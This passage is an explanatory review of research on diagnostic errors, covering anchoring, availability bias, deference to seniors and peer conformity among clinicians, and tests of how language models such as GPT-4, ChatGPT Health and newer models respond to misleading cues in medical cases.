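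Knowledge also seems to protect against availability bias, which is judging a diagnosis more likely because a recent example comes easily to mind. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, 62 residents saw cases of certain diseases and then diagnosed four similar-looking cases with different causes. Residents with more knowledge wrongly repeated an earlier diagnosis an average of 0.35 times across the four cases, compared with 0.97 times for those with less. However, researchers cannot always produce this bias. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports an attempt that produced too few biased errors to replicate an earlier result.

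If knowledge and bias interact in this way, there may be no single answer to how much misdiagnosis each causes. Suppose an early distraction leads a resident to give the misleading diagnosis, but she would have avoided the error had she known the disease better. One reviewer could correctly blame anchoring and another could correctly blame ignorance, because removing either cause would have prevented the error. The experiments do not prove that more knowledge would have prevented her error, because the researchers measured what residents knew and did not assign some of them to learn more. Residents who know more may also be more careful or more able in other ways. Trials of training are needed to test whether teaching doctors about diseases protects them better than teaching them about biases.

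## How do seniority and colleagues' agreement change what clinicians do?

The residents in the Dutch experiments read suggested diagnoses on paper, and nobody was waiting to see whether they agreed. In a hospital, the suggestion often comes from a senior doctor who is in the room and may later write the resident's reference. Researchers mostly study this pressure with simulations in which a trainee treats a mannequin in a mock operating theatre or emergency room, while an actor or colleague plays a senior who makes a serious mistake. The trainee does not know that the mistake is deliberate.

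### An order to transfuse

Sydor and colleagues (2013) ran a simulation with 49 anaesthesia residents at two universities in Ontario, telling them it was an exercise in teamwork. The patient was a Jehovah's Witness who had refused blood under any circumstances. During a crisis in the operation, a consultant anaesthetist told the resident to give blood anyway. The consultant was an actor, but the researchers had introduced him as a new member of staff the residents would soon be working with.

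The researchers randomly assigned each resident to one of two operating teams. Actors playing the nurses, the surgeon and the consultant were formal and impersonal in one team, and relaxed and friendly in the other. Most residents complied with the order, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (2013), a summary on the US government's patient safety website. Most did not question it even in the friendlier team. The researchers also scored how strongly each resident challenged the consultant. The median score did not differ between the teams, but it did differ by year of training. Final-year residents tended to challenge him effectively, while second-years typically asked one question or raised one objection and then stopped.

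Several doctors wrote to the journals that residents might have found the case ambiguous. Bould, Sutherland and colleagues answered in *In reply* (2015) that Canadian law is clear and that both universities teach residents that transfusing a patient against their will is battery. Every resident except one, who had misheard the details, said afterwards that they had known not to give the blood. If so, they did what the consultant said while believing it was wrong. Hindsight may have made them surer of what they had known, but the rule was not obscure. One resident, who had connected the bag of blood to the patient's drip, maintained that he had not really given it because somebody else had made the decision.

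Friedman and colleagues (2015) tested whether the consultant's manner makes a difference. They put 34 trainees through an airway emergency in which the consultant made clearly wrong decisions and the trainee had four opportunities to object. The consultant was strict and dismissive with some trainees, and open with others, inviting their views. The median of the trainees' highest scores was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one, on a scale where 3 means a single question or objection that the trainee does not pursue. AHRQ PSNet's *Power and conflict* (2015) reports this as no significant difference. But the p-value was 0.06, and a study of 34 people could easily miss a moderate effect, so a senior's manner may still matter. It is clearer that most trainees did not firmly challenge even the open consultant.

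Both experiments changed how a stranger behaved for a few minutes, but trainees learn how to treat consultants over years. A resident in the transfusion study recalled advice from his father, also an anaesthetist, to swallow his pride and go along with whatever the consultant said. He had learned to praise each consultant's method and then use a different one for the next consultant. A single friendly session may do little to change this habit.

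### A doctor who will not stop

Other professions also work under doctors' orders. Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, tested 40 Canadian students of respiratory therapy, who were training to manage patients' breathing, and 19 student paramedics. Each student joined a senior doctor who was trying to put a breathing tube into a patient. The doctor, played by an actor with an earpiece, kept failing and would not stop, even as the patient's oxygen level fell. He brushed aside questions and offers of help, and told the student that he, the doctor, was ultimately responsible for what happened.

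Violato and colleagues counted only direct challenges, such as telling the doctor to stop or announcing a different course of action. By that measure, 38 of the 59 students (64%) challenged him. For about half the students, another actor played the patient's distressed sister, who questioned both the doctor and the student. The researchers expected this distraction to make students more obedient, but it made them less obedient.

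| Students who challenged the doctor | Sister present | Sister absent |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory therapy | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Paramedics | 8 of 9 | 7 of 10 |
| All | 25 of 29 | 13 of 30 |

Almost all the difference came from the respiratory therapy students, who were generally more hesitant than the paramedics. In the recordings, the sister's distress seemed to spur some students to act. She may also have made it easier for them to object, because she was already questioning the doctor. A short writing task about errors caused by obedience and how to prevent them, completed a week earlier, had no measurable effect.

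It is hard to say whether real rates would be higher or lower than 64%. The doctors were actors who had learned the procedure for the study, and in some early sessions they were so clumsy that students told them the tube was the wrong way round. A student who noticed that might doubt the whole scene. Staff could also extend the simulation past two minutes if a student seemed about to object, which would raise the number of challenges. All the students had practised speaking up in class about two weeks before. On the other hand, they had less reason to object than they would have had with a patient, because a mannequin cannot suffer brain damage.

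The study also had no version in which a fellow student made the same mistake, so we can't say how much of the hesitation was due to the doctor's rank. Some of the 21 might have been just as reluctant to interrupt a classmate.

AHRQ PSNet compares the transfusion study to a classic experiment that avoided some of these problems because the nurses did not know they were in a study. In 1966, Hofling and colleagues had an unknown doctor telephone 22 nurses on hospital wards and order twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Twenty-one set out to give it before an observer stopped them. In a similar experiment by Rank and Jacobson in 1977, the nurses were familiar with the drug and free to consult one another, and only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. Nurses' attitudes to doctors may also have changed in those 11 years.

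### Hints instead of objections

On average, the 21 students who never challenged the doctor still made four suggestions or asked four questions, and read the patient's oxygen level aloud five times. Those who did challenge him averaged three of each, though their sessions were shorter. One student stood back from the bed with hands clasped and remarked that 74% was "a little low". Another asked whether the doctor needed the bed higher. Violato and colleagues note that such remarks are easier to make than a direct challenge, but easier to dismiss.

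Interviews with eight obstetric residents in Ottawa help explain why juniors speak this way. In *Facing hierarchy* (Garber, Posner and colleagues, 2022), each resident managed a simulated labour in which the baby's heart trace was abnormal enough to warrant an urgent caesarean. The supervising physician, played by a more senior resident, wanted to wait. Interviewers later asked the residents what they had been thinking and how they had tried to change the decision.

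Some residents only described the heart trace and felt that their duty ended there, because the decision belonged to the supervisor. Others chose their facts and words to lead her towards a caesarean without openly disagreeing. One wanted her to "come up with the decision on their own". Another tried to convey urgency but avoided phrases as explicit as "this baby might die". A few were ready to object openly, to bring in a senior nurse or another specialist, or even to move the patient to the operating theatre without the supervisor's agreement. One of them said she was with the patient the whole time and felt too responsible to let the delay continue.

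Hinting appeals to a junior who is unsure because it embarrasses nobody if the supervisor is right, and if the supervisor is wrong, she can change course without admitting it. But a hint works only if the supervisor recognises it as disagreement. A supervisor who has already decided that the trace is acceptable may hear "the heart rate has dropped again" as an update. Senior staff may also misjudge how much disagreement there is around them. In *Conflict in intensive care units*, Jabaley, Brummell and colleagues (2026) review studies from Europe and the United States in which physicians consistently rated collaboration with nurses more highly than the nurses did, and infer that physicians probably underestimate the conflict that others experience.

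The residents gave different reasons for holding back. One thought she might be wrong, since she was still learning. Another worried about getting a job, and a third did not want to damage the patient's trust in the supervisor. Only the first reason is informational influence. Garber and colleagues interviewed only eight people, all from one hospital programme, so their study cannot show how common each reason is. The interviews also took place in the weeks after a group discussion of the scenario, which may have affected what the residents remembered.

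One resident who lost the argument later reasoned that waiting would probably have made no difference to the baby. Garber and colleagues describe this as a way of coping with having given in. It suggests that a junior can go along with a decision first and then find reasons to think it acceptable. A single interview remark is weak evidence for this, but if it happens, it matters for diagnosis, because the next clinician to ask her about the case would hear a sincere second opinion in favour of waiting.

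### Does a senior's opinion change the diagnosis?

Most of this research measures whether juniors stay silent or carry out an order. Giving blood to a patient who has refused it is wrong whatever the diagnosis, and the students who watched the failed intubation all realised the patient was in danger. A senior may also lead a junior to believe the wrong diagnosis, but there is much less evidence of that.

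The nearest simulation is in *Observational Study of Conformity in Yet Another Medical Learning Environment* (2023), which paired 42 third-year medical students with 42 first-year residents. Each pair examined a simulated patient for about ten minutes before a preceptor, a physician who teaches trainees, came in. He suggested a diagnosis or treatment that was possible but fitted the case less well than another, then left after two or three minutes. In one case, the patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The preceptor suggested hyperosmolar hyperglycaemic state, another emergency involving very high blood sugar.

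Sixteen of the 42 pairs (38%) acted on the suggestion, far fewer than the 80% or more that the researchers had expected. The preceptor had left before the pairs decided, so they had less reason to pretend to agree with him, although other trainees were watching on a screen. Those who followed him are therefore more likely to have believed him. But no pairs managed the same cases without a suggestion, and some might have chosen the weaker diagnosis anyway. The researchers did not ask the learners what they believed, and acknowledge that some may have thought the suggestion was correct.

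In every pair, the student followed the resident, whether or not the resident followed the preceptor. One student began to take off her protective equipment on the preceptor's advice, then stopped when she noticed the resident had kept hers on. The researchers suggest that the strongest pressure may come from the person one step up the hierarchy rather than the person at the top. However, the residents usually led the case and the students rarely proposed a diagnosis of their own, so many students may never have had a separate opinion to give up.

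A test of deference to authority would need to give similar doctors the same suggestion, from a consultant in some cases and from a junior in others. It would then need to compare the difference in the doctors' responses with the difference in how often consultants and juniors are right. None of these simulations did this. The Dutch residents accepted about half of the wrong suggestions in written cases with no senior in the room, so an opinion can be persuasive even when rank has little influence.

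In a simulation that Garber and colleagues cite, respiratory therapists were more likely to challenge a female attending physician than a male one who made the same mistake, and their challenges to her were more assertive and effective. A physician's sex is not evidence of whether a decision in an emergency is right, so the therapists were responding to something besides the evidence. However, the study measured whether they spoke up, not what they believed.

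### Following colleagues into the wrong answer

Pressure to agree can also come from people of the same rank. In Asch's original line-matching experiment, the other members of the group were accomplices who gave the same wrong answer on 12 rounds. *Conformity and Obedience*, a psychology textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges, reports that 76% of participants went along with the group at least once, but that participants gave the group's answer on only a third of those rounds overall. The first figure is much higher because it counts a person who gave way once the same as one who gave way every time.

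*Conformity of behaviors among medical students* (Beran, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2012) tested whether peers can influence a medical procedure without being present. Sixty final-year students at the University of Calgary came in 14 groups of three to six to learn how to draw fluid from a knee joint. They watched a video showing where to insert the needle, and then each tried it alone on a model knee in another room. The researchers randomly assigned each group to a model with unmarked skin or one with needle holes in the wrong place. The instructions were to ignore any marks.

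Of the 36 students with the marked knee, 31 (86%) inserted the needle in the wrong place, compared with 14 of 24 (58%) with the unmarked one. Most students would have missed even without the misleading holes, which raised the error rate by 28 percentage points. The students had very little experience of the procedure, so they had good reason to look for guidance, but all of them had named the correct site aloud before inserting the needle.

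In interviews, every student with the marked knee said they had noticed the holes and assumed that earlier students had made them. Fifteen said they had used the holes because they were unsure. Nine said that following other students' marks was normal, and pointed out that everyone puts the needle into the same large hole on the training model for lumbar punctures. The remaining 12 said they had reconsidered or had not been influenced. If all 24 who gave reasons for following the marks missed the correct site, then seven of the other 12 (58%) missed it too, the same rate as with the unmarked knee. This fits the students' accounts, in which the marks misled about two thirds of them and had no effect on the rest.

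Beran and colleagues attribute the result to a need to belong to the group, though they allow for other motives. The students' accounts fit informational influence better. No classmate was in the room to approve or disapprove, and students who were unsure treated the holes as evidence of where the needle should go, which would be reasonable on most training models. The researchers also counted any needle outside the correct area as wrong, even if it missed the holes, so some students may just have been distracted. They assigned whole groups to each model but analysed the students individually, so their statistics overstate how certain the result is.

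Kaba (2016), in *Group Conformity in Interprofessional Teams*, a doctoral thesis from the same university, adapted Asch's design more directly. Medical and nursing students reported a patient's vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, after hearing accomplices report incorrect values. According to the *Observational Study of Conformity in Yet Another Medical Learning Environment*, more than 95% reported at least one incorrect value, even though they had already shown they could take the measurements correctly. This figure again counts students who conformed at least once, so the share of measurements on which they conformed could be lower. Kaba found that nursing students felt more pressure to conform than medical students did.

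The students then tended to choose a diagnosis that matched the incorrect vital signs. This is some of the most direct evidence here that agreement among colleagues can lead to a wrong diagnosis, but it does not show whether the students believed the numbers or only went along with them. Doubting one's own pulse count is sensible when several other people have measured the same patient and agree on a different number.

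Trainees also report feeling this pressure at work. In *Experiences of pressure to conform in postgraduate medical education* (2018), more than 85% of residents reported feeling pressure to go along with other people's ideas even when the ideas seemed wrong. The pressure came from people with more years of education, not from those with fewer. In *A multi-method exploratory study of health professional students' experiences with compliance behaviours* (2020), Violato, King and Bulut surveyed students from ten health disciplines at four institutions and found that they regularly experienced both obedience and conformity. Surveys like these cannot show how often the other people were wrong.

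### When colleagues' answers help

In *Experimental evidence for structured information-sharing networks reducing medical errors*, Centola and colleagues (2023) found that clinicians who saw their peers' genuine answers made fewer diagnostic errors and recommended better treatments than those who reflected alone. Nearly 3,000 clinicians assessed written cases online, each answering alone at first. Some then saw anonymous answers from other clinicians in their network and could revise their own. The rest had the same opportunities to revise but saw nobody else's answers. The least accurate clinicians in the networks improved significantly, and the most accurate did not get worse.

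If everyone had moved towards the group's average, the best clinicians should have become less accurate. In an invented example, a patient's true risk of a disease is 20%, and three clinicians estimate it at 20%, 50% and 65%, an average of 45%. If all three move halfway to the average, their estimates become 32.5%, 47.5% and 55%. The most accurate clinician is now less accurate, the other two are more accurate, and the average is still 45%. If the accurate clinician stays at 20% while the other two move, the average falls to about 41% and nobody becomes less accurate. A network can therefore improve the group's accuracy if people who are right change their answers less than people who are wrong. That could happen because clinicians who know a disease well are more confident about it.

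The experiments in Calgary differed from this one in several ways.

| Experiment | How students or clinicians learned of peers' answers | What they did beforehand | Peers' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee procedure | Anonymous needle holes | Named the correct site aloud | Always wrong |
| Vital signs | Heard them from people in the room | Showed they could measure correctly | Wrong by design |
| Clinician networks | Anonymous answers on a screen | Gave their own answer alone | Genuine, so often right |

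Anonymity reduces the social pressure to agree and hides rank, so a consultant's answer counts for no more than anyone else's. But anonymity cannot explain the whole difference. Deutsch and Gerard's students made almost as many conforming errors behind partitions as face to face, and the students with the marked knee followed classmates they could not identify. Naming the correct site beforehand did not prevent this.

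The most important difference is probably the quality of the peers' answers. In the knee experiment, revisions could only do harm, while the networks also allowed helpful revisions, which had the greater effect. The same readiness to learn from colleagues could therefore have lowered accuracy in Calgary and raised it in the networks. The Calgary experiments show what happens to students whose colleagues are unanimously wrong, but not how often students face that situation on a ward.

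The clinicians in the networks also gave their first answers independently, which can make the majority answer more accurate. Suppose five doctors answer a yes-or-no question about a patient and each is right 60% of the time. If they answer independently, the majority is right 68% of the time, and with nine doctors this rises to 73%. If the first doctor speaks and the others repeat her answer, as may happen when a consultant leads a ward round, the majority is right only 60% of the time, however many doctors there are.

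Independent answers do not help when most doctors share the same misconception. If each doctor in the example is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 32% of the time and a majority vote of nine 27%. Open argument does not reliably correct a group either. Jabaley and colleagues cite meta-analyses, mostly of teams outside medicine, in which disagreement about the task was only weakly associated with team performance overall. A junior who speaks up can improve a diagnosis only if she has noticed something the others missed and they take it into account.

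## Do language models fix on a misleading detail in a case?

*Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a misleading detail sways language models by adding one sentence to each of 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams. In the resulting test, BiasMedQA, each question describes a patient and offers four or five possible answers, and the added sentence names a wrong one. The sentence has seven versions, each based on a bias that researchers had described in doctors. One version tells the model that it is "initially confident" of the wrong answer, another says that the model recently gave that diagnosis to a similar patient, and a third says that the patient is convinced of it.

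GPT-4, the best of the six models in the study, answered 72.7% of the questions correctly without an added sentence and 67.9% with the sentence about a recent patient. The sentence about its own initial confidence made almost no difference. GPT-3.5 was much easier to mislead. Its accuracy fell from 49.7% to 23.9% when the added sentence claimed that most colleagues favoured the wrong answer, though that tests social proof more than anchoring.

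Some of these drops may not be errors of reasoning. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 62.7% when it was told that doctors most often give such patients the diagnosis in question, which would be good evidence if it were true. In another test sentence, the hospital has been "using" the wrong answer for ten years, which makes little sense when the answer is a disease. Schmidgall and colleagues concede that their sentences are somewhat simplistic, and they expected models to do worse with the subtler cues of real practice.

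*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), a broader study of bias in language models, repeated the test on eight newer or smaller models. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the five strongest.

| Model | Accuracy with no added sentence | "Initially confident" | Recent similar patient | Patient is convinced | Average of all seven sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
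| o4-mini | 92.5% | −3.2 | −1.7 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.5% | −3.1 | −5.0 | −4.1 | −6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.3% | −4.9 | −4.2 | −3.6 | −4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.0% | −4.2 | −4.5 | −1.2 | −4.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 77.5% | −10.5 | −10.0 | −12.0 | −14.4 |

GPT-4.1 answered far more questions correctly than GPT-4 had, but the sentence about a recent patient lowered both models' scores by about five points. More medical knowledge did not reliably make a model harder to mislead. The most resistant model, o4-mini, is the only one in the table that Mekky and colleagues class as a reasoning model. They suggest that extended reasoning protects against this kind of cue, but one model is thin evidence for that. o4-mini also had the most medical knowledge, which could explain its resistance, since a model is less likely to change an answer it gives with high confidence. The exam questions have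 also been public for years, so some of the answers may have been in newer models' pretraining data.

### The residents' cases, given to ChatGPT

BiasMedQA has no human comparison group. In *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024) compared ChatGPT with residents from the Dutch experiments, which they had helped to run. They gave ChatGPT 42 vignettes from five of those experiments, which had involved 265 residents, and asked it for the most likely diagnosis.

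In three of the experiments, the misleading element was part of the case. One vignette describes a patient with stomach cancer. The altered version adds that he smokes, has long taken anti-inflammatory painkillers for arthritis and has a father who had a stomach ulcer. Some residents diagnosed an ulcer, and ChatGPT also gave diagnoses that followed such details. Other vignettes described the patient as aggressive, distrustful or contemptuous, without hinting at a wrong disease. In the other two experiments, the misleading element came before the case. Residents first assessed either a diagnosis in another patient or a Wikipedia page about a disease, then diagnosed patients who looked similar but had something else.

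| Misleading element | Residents correct, without and with it | GPT-4 correct, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting detail at the beginning | 54%, 39% | 58%, 25% |
| Distracting detail at the end | 54%, 44% | 58%, 34% |
| Disruptive patient (first experiment) | 64%, 54% | 67%, 50% |
| Disruptive patient (second experiment) | 51%, 41% | 63%, 50% |
| Earlier look-alike patient | 55%, 39% | 75%, 75% |
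| Earlier Wikipedia page | 70%, 56% | 50%, 50% |

Across the three experiments with the misleading element inside the case, accuracy fell by an average of 12 percentage points for residents and 21 for GPT-4. A distracting detail at the beginning had the largest effect on both, lowering residents' accuracy by 15 points and GPT-4's by 33. GPT-4's results did not differ significantly from the residents' in any of the three experiments, so its larger drops don't establish that it was more easily misled. The experiments averaged only about eight cases each, and with eight cases, a fall from 63% to 50% is a difference of one case. Schmidt and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same vignettes 50 times, which shows how consistently it answered but does not make up for the small number of cases.

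Part of the shift may have been justified, as with the old prostate cancer in the experiment by Al Essa and colleagues. Long use of anti-inflammatory painkillers does make an ulcer more likely. The drop for disruptive patients is harder to defend, because contempt for the doctor is not a sign of any particular disease. Schmidt and colleagues think ChatGPT may have treated the behaviour as a symptom. It occasionally is one, since low blood sugar or an infection can make a patient aggressive, but it was not in these cases.

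The earlier look-alike patient misled residents but not GPT-4, whose answers stayed the same even when the researchers told it to keep the earlier cases in mind. Yet on BiasMedQA, a sentence about a similar recent patient lowered its accuracy. The BiasMedQA question states that the patients are similar and names the disease, while the Dutch residents had to notice the likeness and remember the earlier diagnosis. GPT-4 may have responded mainly to the description of the current patient. With so few look-alike cases, though, a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

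### The same facts in different words

Comparing two versions of a case is a cleaner test when the change between them adds no information, because a good reasoner should give the same answer to both. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, wrote ten pairs of vignettes, each pair designed to test for a different bias. Both vignettes in a pair contained the same clinical facts. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as each of 500 invented clinicians, who differed in specialty, experience, gender and location.

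In *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025), 75% of GPT-4's answers recommended lung cancer surgery when the vignette gave the operation's results as survival rates, but only 12% did when it gave the same results as death rates. The gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 in earlier studies of doctors who saw a similar scenario.

In the vignette closest to anchoring, only the order of the facts changed. GPT-4 always included a pulmonary embolism among the possible diagnoses when the case began with the patient coughing up blood, but did so only 26% of the time when it began with the patient's chronic lung disease. The order is a weak reason to leave out a potentially fatal clot when the patient is coughing up blood in both versions, even though writers tend to start with the problem they think is most important.

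GPT-4 also showed extreme hindsight bias, judging the same treatment inappropriate in 85% of its answers when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well. But it showed almost no neglect of base rates. It interpreted a screening test correctly 94% of the time when the disease was common and 93% when it was rare. Doctors often get this kind of problem wrong. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect for the surgery, and it was less likely to order a test when the vignette described pressure to do so. If the models' tendencies came simply from copying doctors' habits, the models should have reproduced doctors' weaknesses more evenly.

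The 500 clinicians make the study look larger than it was, because none of their characteristics significantly changed how biased the answers were. In effect, one model answered the same question 500 times. The study also tested each bias with only one pair of vignettes, and another pair might have produced a much larger or smaller gap. The comparison with doctors has another weakness, because the doctors answered different versions of the questions in separate studies.

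### A trip to Nigeria and 22 models

A team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York gave clinicians and models the same cases. *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, by Nadkarni and Omar, describes a bank of 100 cases, each with four possible diagnoses. One diagnosis is correct, and another is tempting because of a single detail, such as a trip, a job or a family illness. Each case has a version with the detail and one without it, both with the same four options. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days. The correct answer is an upper respiratory tract infection, but one version adds that he returned from Nigeria about a week ago, which makes malaria tempting.

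The 47 clinicians were 20 senior doctors, 17 doctors in training, eight medical students and two people in other clinical roles. Each answered 24 vignettes drawn from 21 of the cases, and half of the vignettes included a cue. In June 2026 the team tested 22 models on all 100 cases, with the options in four different orders. Clinicians and models both had to pick the single most probable diagnosis. The table shows the results for the 21 shared cases and for the full set. For the full set, the team reported results for a panel of 20 models and a panel of the three strongest, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

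| Who answered | Cases | Chose the tempting diagnosis, without and with the cue | Chose the correct diagnosis, without and with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21 | 2.0%, 27.8% | 86.3%, 54.6% |
| All 22 models | 21 | 1.4%, 84.9% | 90.9%, 12.4% |
| Three strongest models | 21 | 0.1%, 59.4% | 99.1%, 39.0% |
| Panel of 20 models | 100 | 23.1%, 57.9% | 61.2%, 35.4% |
| Three strongest models | 100 | 22.6%, 50.7% | 65.2%, 44.7% |

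The models did slightly better than the clinicians on the shared cases without the cue, but chose the tempting diagnosis about three times as often as the clinicians when the cue was present. GPT-5.5 was the least affected, but it still chose that diagnosis in 53.6% of cases with a cue, nearly twice the clinicians' rate. Google's small Gemma 4 26B chose it in all of them. The models chose it more often than the clinicians in each of the 21 cases, so a few unusual cases cannot explain the difference.

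### How much of the gap would survive a fairer test?

The 21 shared cases seem to have misled models unusually often. All 100 cases carry equal weight in the averages, so subtracting the 21 gives the results for the other 79. In those, the cue raised the rate of choosing the tempting diagnosis from about 29% to 50% for the 20-model panel and from about 29% to 48% for the three strongest models. These rises of about 20 points are smaller than the clinicians' 26-point rise on the shared cases. No clinicians answered the other 79, so nobody knows whether models would still have been easier to sway than clinicians there.

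The correct answers to those 79 cases also look less certain. Even without a cue, the three strongest models agreed with the answer key only about 56% of the time, compared with 99% on the shared cases. The cases may be harder, or some of the tempting diagnoses may themselves be reasonable answers.

A related doubt is whether the intended answers to the 21 shared cases remain the most probable once the cue is added. Nadkarni and Omar point out that clinicians chose the intended answer 86% of the time when there was no cue. This supports the answer key for that version but is little evidence for the version with the cue. For that, the study relies on its own physicians, who checked the cases against prevalence data and guidelines and removed or revised any in which the cue might have made the tempting diagnosis correct.

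The Nigerian trip shows why this judgement matters. Malaria is very unlikely in a feverish young man who has not travelled, but a trip to a country where it is common makes it many times more likely. Doctors learn to test any such patient for it, because it can kill within days and is treatable. Suppose that of 1,000 men like this one, 600 have an ordinary respiratory infection and 150 have malaria (these numbers are invented). Respiratory infection is then the right answer to the question, but a doctor who sent all 1,000 home without a blood test would miss 150 cases of malaria. A good doctor would say "probably a virus, but we need to rule out malaria today", but the question's four options don't allow that answer.

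Caution does not seem to explain most of the choices, however. When clinicians picked the tempting diagnosis, the form asked them why. For the 157 such choices in versions with a cue, clinicians said 96 times that they had anchored on a detail, 52 times that they thought the diagnosis most probable, and only twice that they were ruling out something serious. The team also ran a word search on 500 of the models' explanations of cases with a cue. Under the standard instructions, only 2.6% contained language about risk, although a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Telling the models to give more weight to common causes reduced their errors considerably, which suggests that they had the relevant knowledge but did not use it unprompted.

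Nadkarni and Omar switched off the models' reasoning modes to test all 22 under the same conditions, so the result is a poor guide to how a reasoning model would perform in normal use. The comparison with these clinicians may be fairer than it sounds, though, because they also answered quickly. Their median time on vignettes with a cue was 9 seconds when they were right and 12 seconds when they chose the tempting diagnosis.

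The clinicians' rate of 27.8% is also less stable than the models'. When a case included a cue, the 12 family medicine specialists chose the tempting diagnosis only 4.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the medical students. The rate was 40.7% among the 26 participants from the United States and 13.2% among the 17 from Israel. These groups are small, and specialty, training and country overlap, but a different mix of participants could have changed the average considerably. All four groups still had a lower rate than the three strongest models, at 59.4%.

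On the shared cases, the models gave the detail much more weight than the clinicians did. The study provides weaker evidence that the models gave it too much weight. If the detail is strong evidence, some of the clinicians may have been wrong to react to it so little. To settle the question, researchers would need cases where they know from real patients how much the detail raises the probability of the disease. They could then compare the change in each group's estimates with the correct change.

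### A friend says it's nothing serious

Patients also pass on what other people have told them. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, and a team at Mount Sinai that included Nadkarni and Omar tested it within days. The team wrote 60 vignettes in the patient's voice and asked the chatbot how urgently the patient needed care (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). It had to answer with one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

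Half the versions of each vignette included someone else's opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". The opinion had an effect only in borderline cases, where physicians had accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. In those cases, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with the opinion and in 8 of 240 (3.3%) without it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues summarise this as the effect of family or friends playing down the symptoms, with most of the shifts towards less urgent care. But some of the remarks were false alarms, and barely more than half of the shifts with or without a remark (21 of 40) were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifted recommendations in cases with a remark, 30 were still acceptable. A remark could therefore change the advice, but the experiment gives little evidence that it made the advice unsafe.

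Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a remark had no significant effect in the clear cases that needed care within two days or sooner. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 17.9% of responses without a remark and in 13.4% with one. In their reply to the journal's reviewers, the researchers suggest that context matters more in borderline cases because the model is most uncertain there. Sensible reasoning would produce the same pattern, because a friend who can see the patient has only a little evidence about how ill they look, which should change a decision only when the alternatives are almost equally good.

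The study's better-known result is that ChatGPT Health sent patients to a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. All 64 responses came from four vignettes about two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors involved one condition, a worsening asthma attack. In one version, the patient's blood contained too much carbon dioxide, a sign that breathing was beginning to fail. ChatGPT Health identified this as a warning sign but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. This looks like fixing on a reassuring detail, although the researchers did not test a version in which the patient could not finish a sentence.

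The answer format can matter as much as any detail in the case. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used their own asthma case to test other models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the runs with letter choices and in all 25 with free answers. The effect reversed with the original emergency vignettes. Six models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses in the original format, but in 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely. All of those free answers told the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring counted as less urgent than going to the emergency department.

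Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on all 16 versions of two emergencies from the original ChatGPT Health test. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, with or without a friend's remark. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 versions of the asthma case and 9 of 16 of the other, and was especially inconsistent with the remark. So a cue that has no effect on one model may affect another of similar strength. In the comparison of 22 models with clinicians, the models also had to answer with a letter, and nobody has checked what they would have written about the man back from Nigeria in a free response.

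### Cases that unfold over several rounds

In all these tests the model receives the whole case at once. Anchoring means adjusting too little to later information, so a test that reveals the case in stages should test it more directly. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues built such a test from 20 difficult blood cancer cases in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026). Each case has three rounds: a first visit, a hospital stay, and a final stage with detailed genetic results. In each round the model requests one piece of information at a time and decides when to give a diagnosis and treatment plan. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score of the 32 models, 68%.

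Braitsch and colleagues followed 630 pairs of a model and a case from the first round to the last. In 323 pairs the first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, and 212 of these (65.6%) were still not fully right at the end. They describe this as pronounced anchoring. But of the 307 pairs that began with the right diagnosis, 156 (50.8%) ended with one that was wrong or only partly right. A model that stuck to its first answer would have kept more of these correct diagnoses, unless the right answer had changed.

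In many cases the answer needed for a full score had changed, because the standard rose with each round. Naming the disease was enough early on, but by the third round a full score required the exact subtype and risk group. In one case the models correctly diagnosed myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, in the first round. By the third it had become acute myeloid leukaemia, and the models diagnosed that too. They were still only partly right because they left out details of the classification, and 26 of the 29 models that had started with a correct diagnosis were counted as having got worse. Yet changing a diagnosis when the disease changes is the opposite of anchoring. Braitsch and colleagues acknowledge that most of these failures concerned the subtype, but they stretch the term a long way by saying that the models anchored on a level of detail rather than on a wrong disease.

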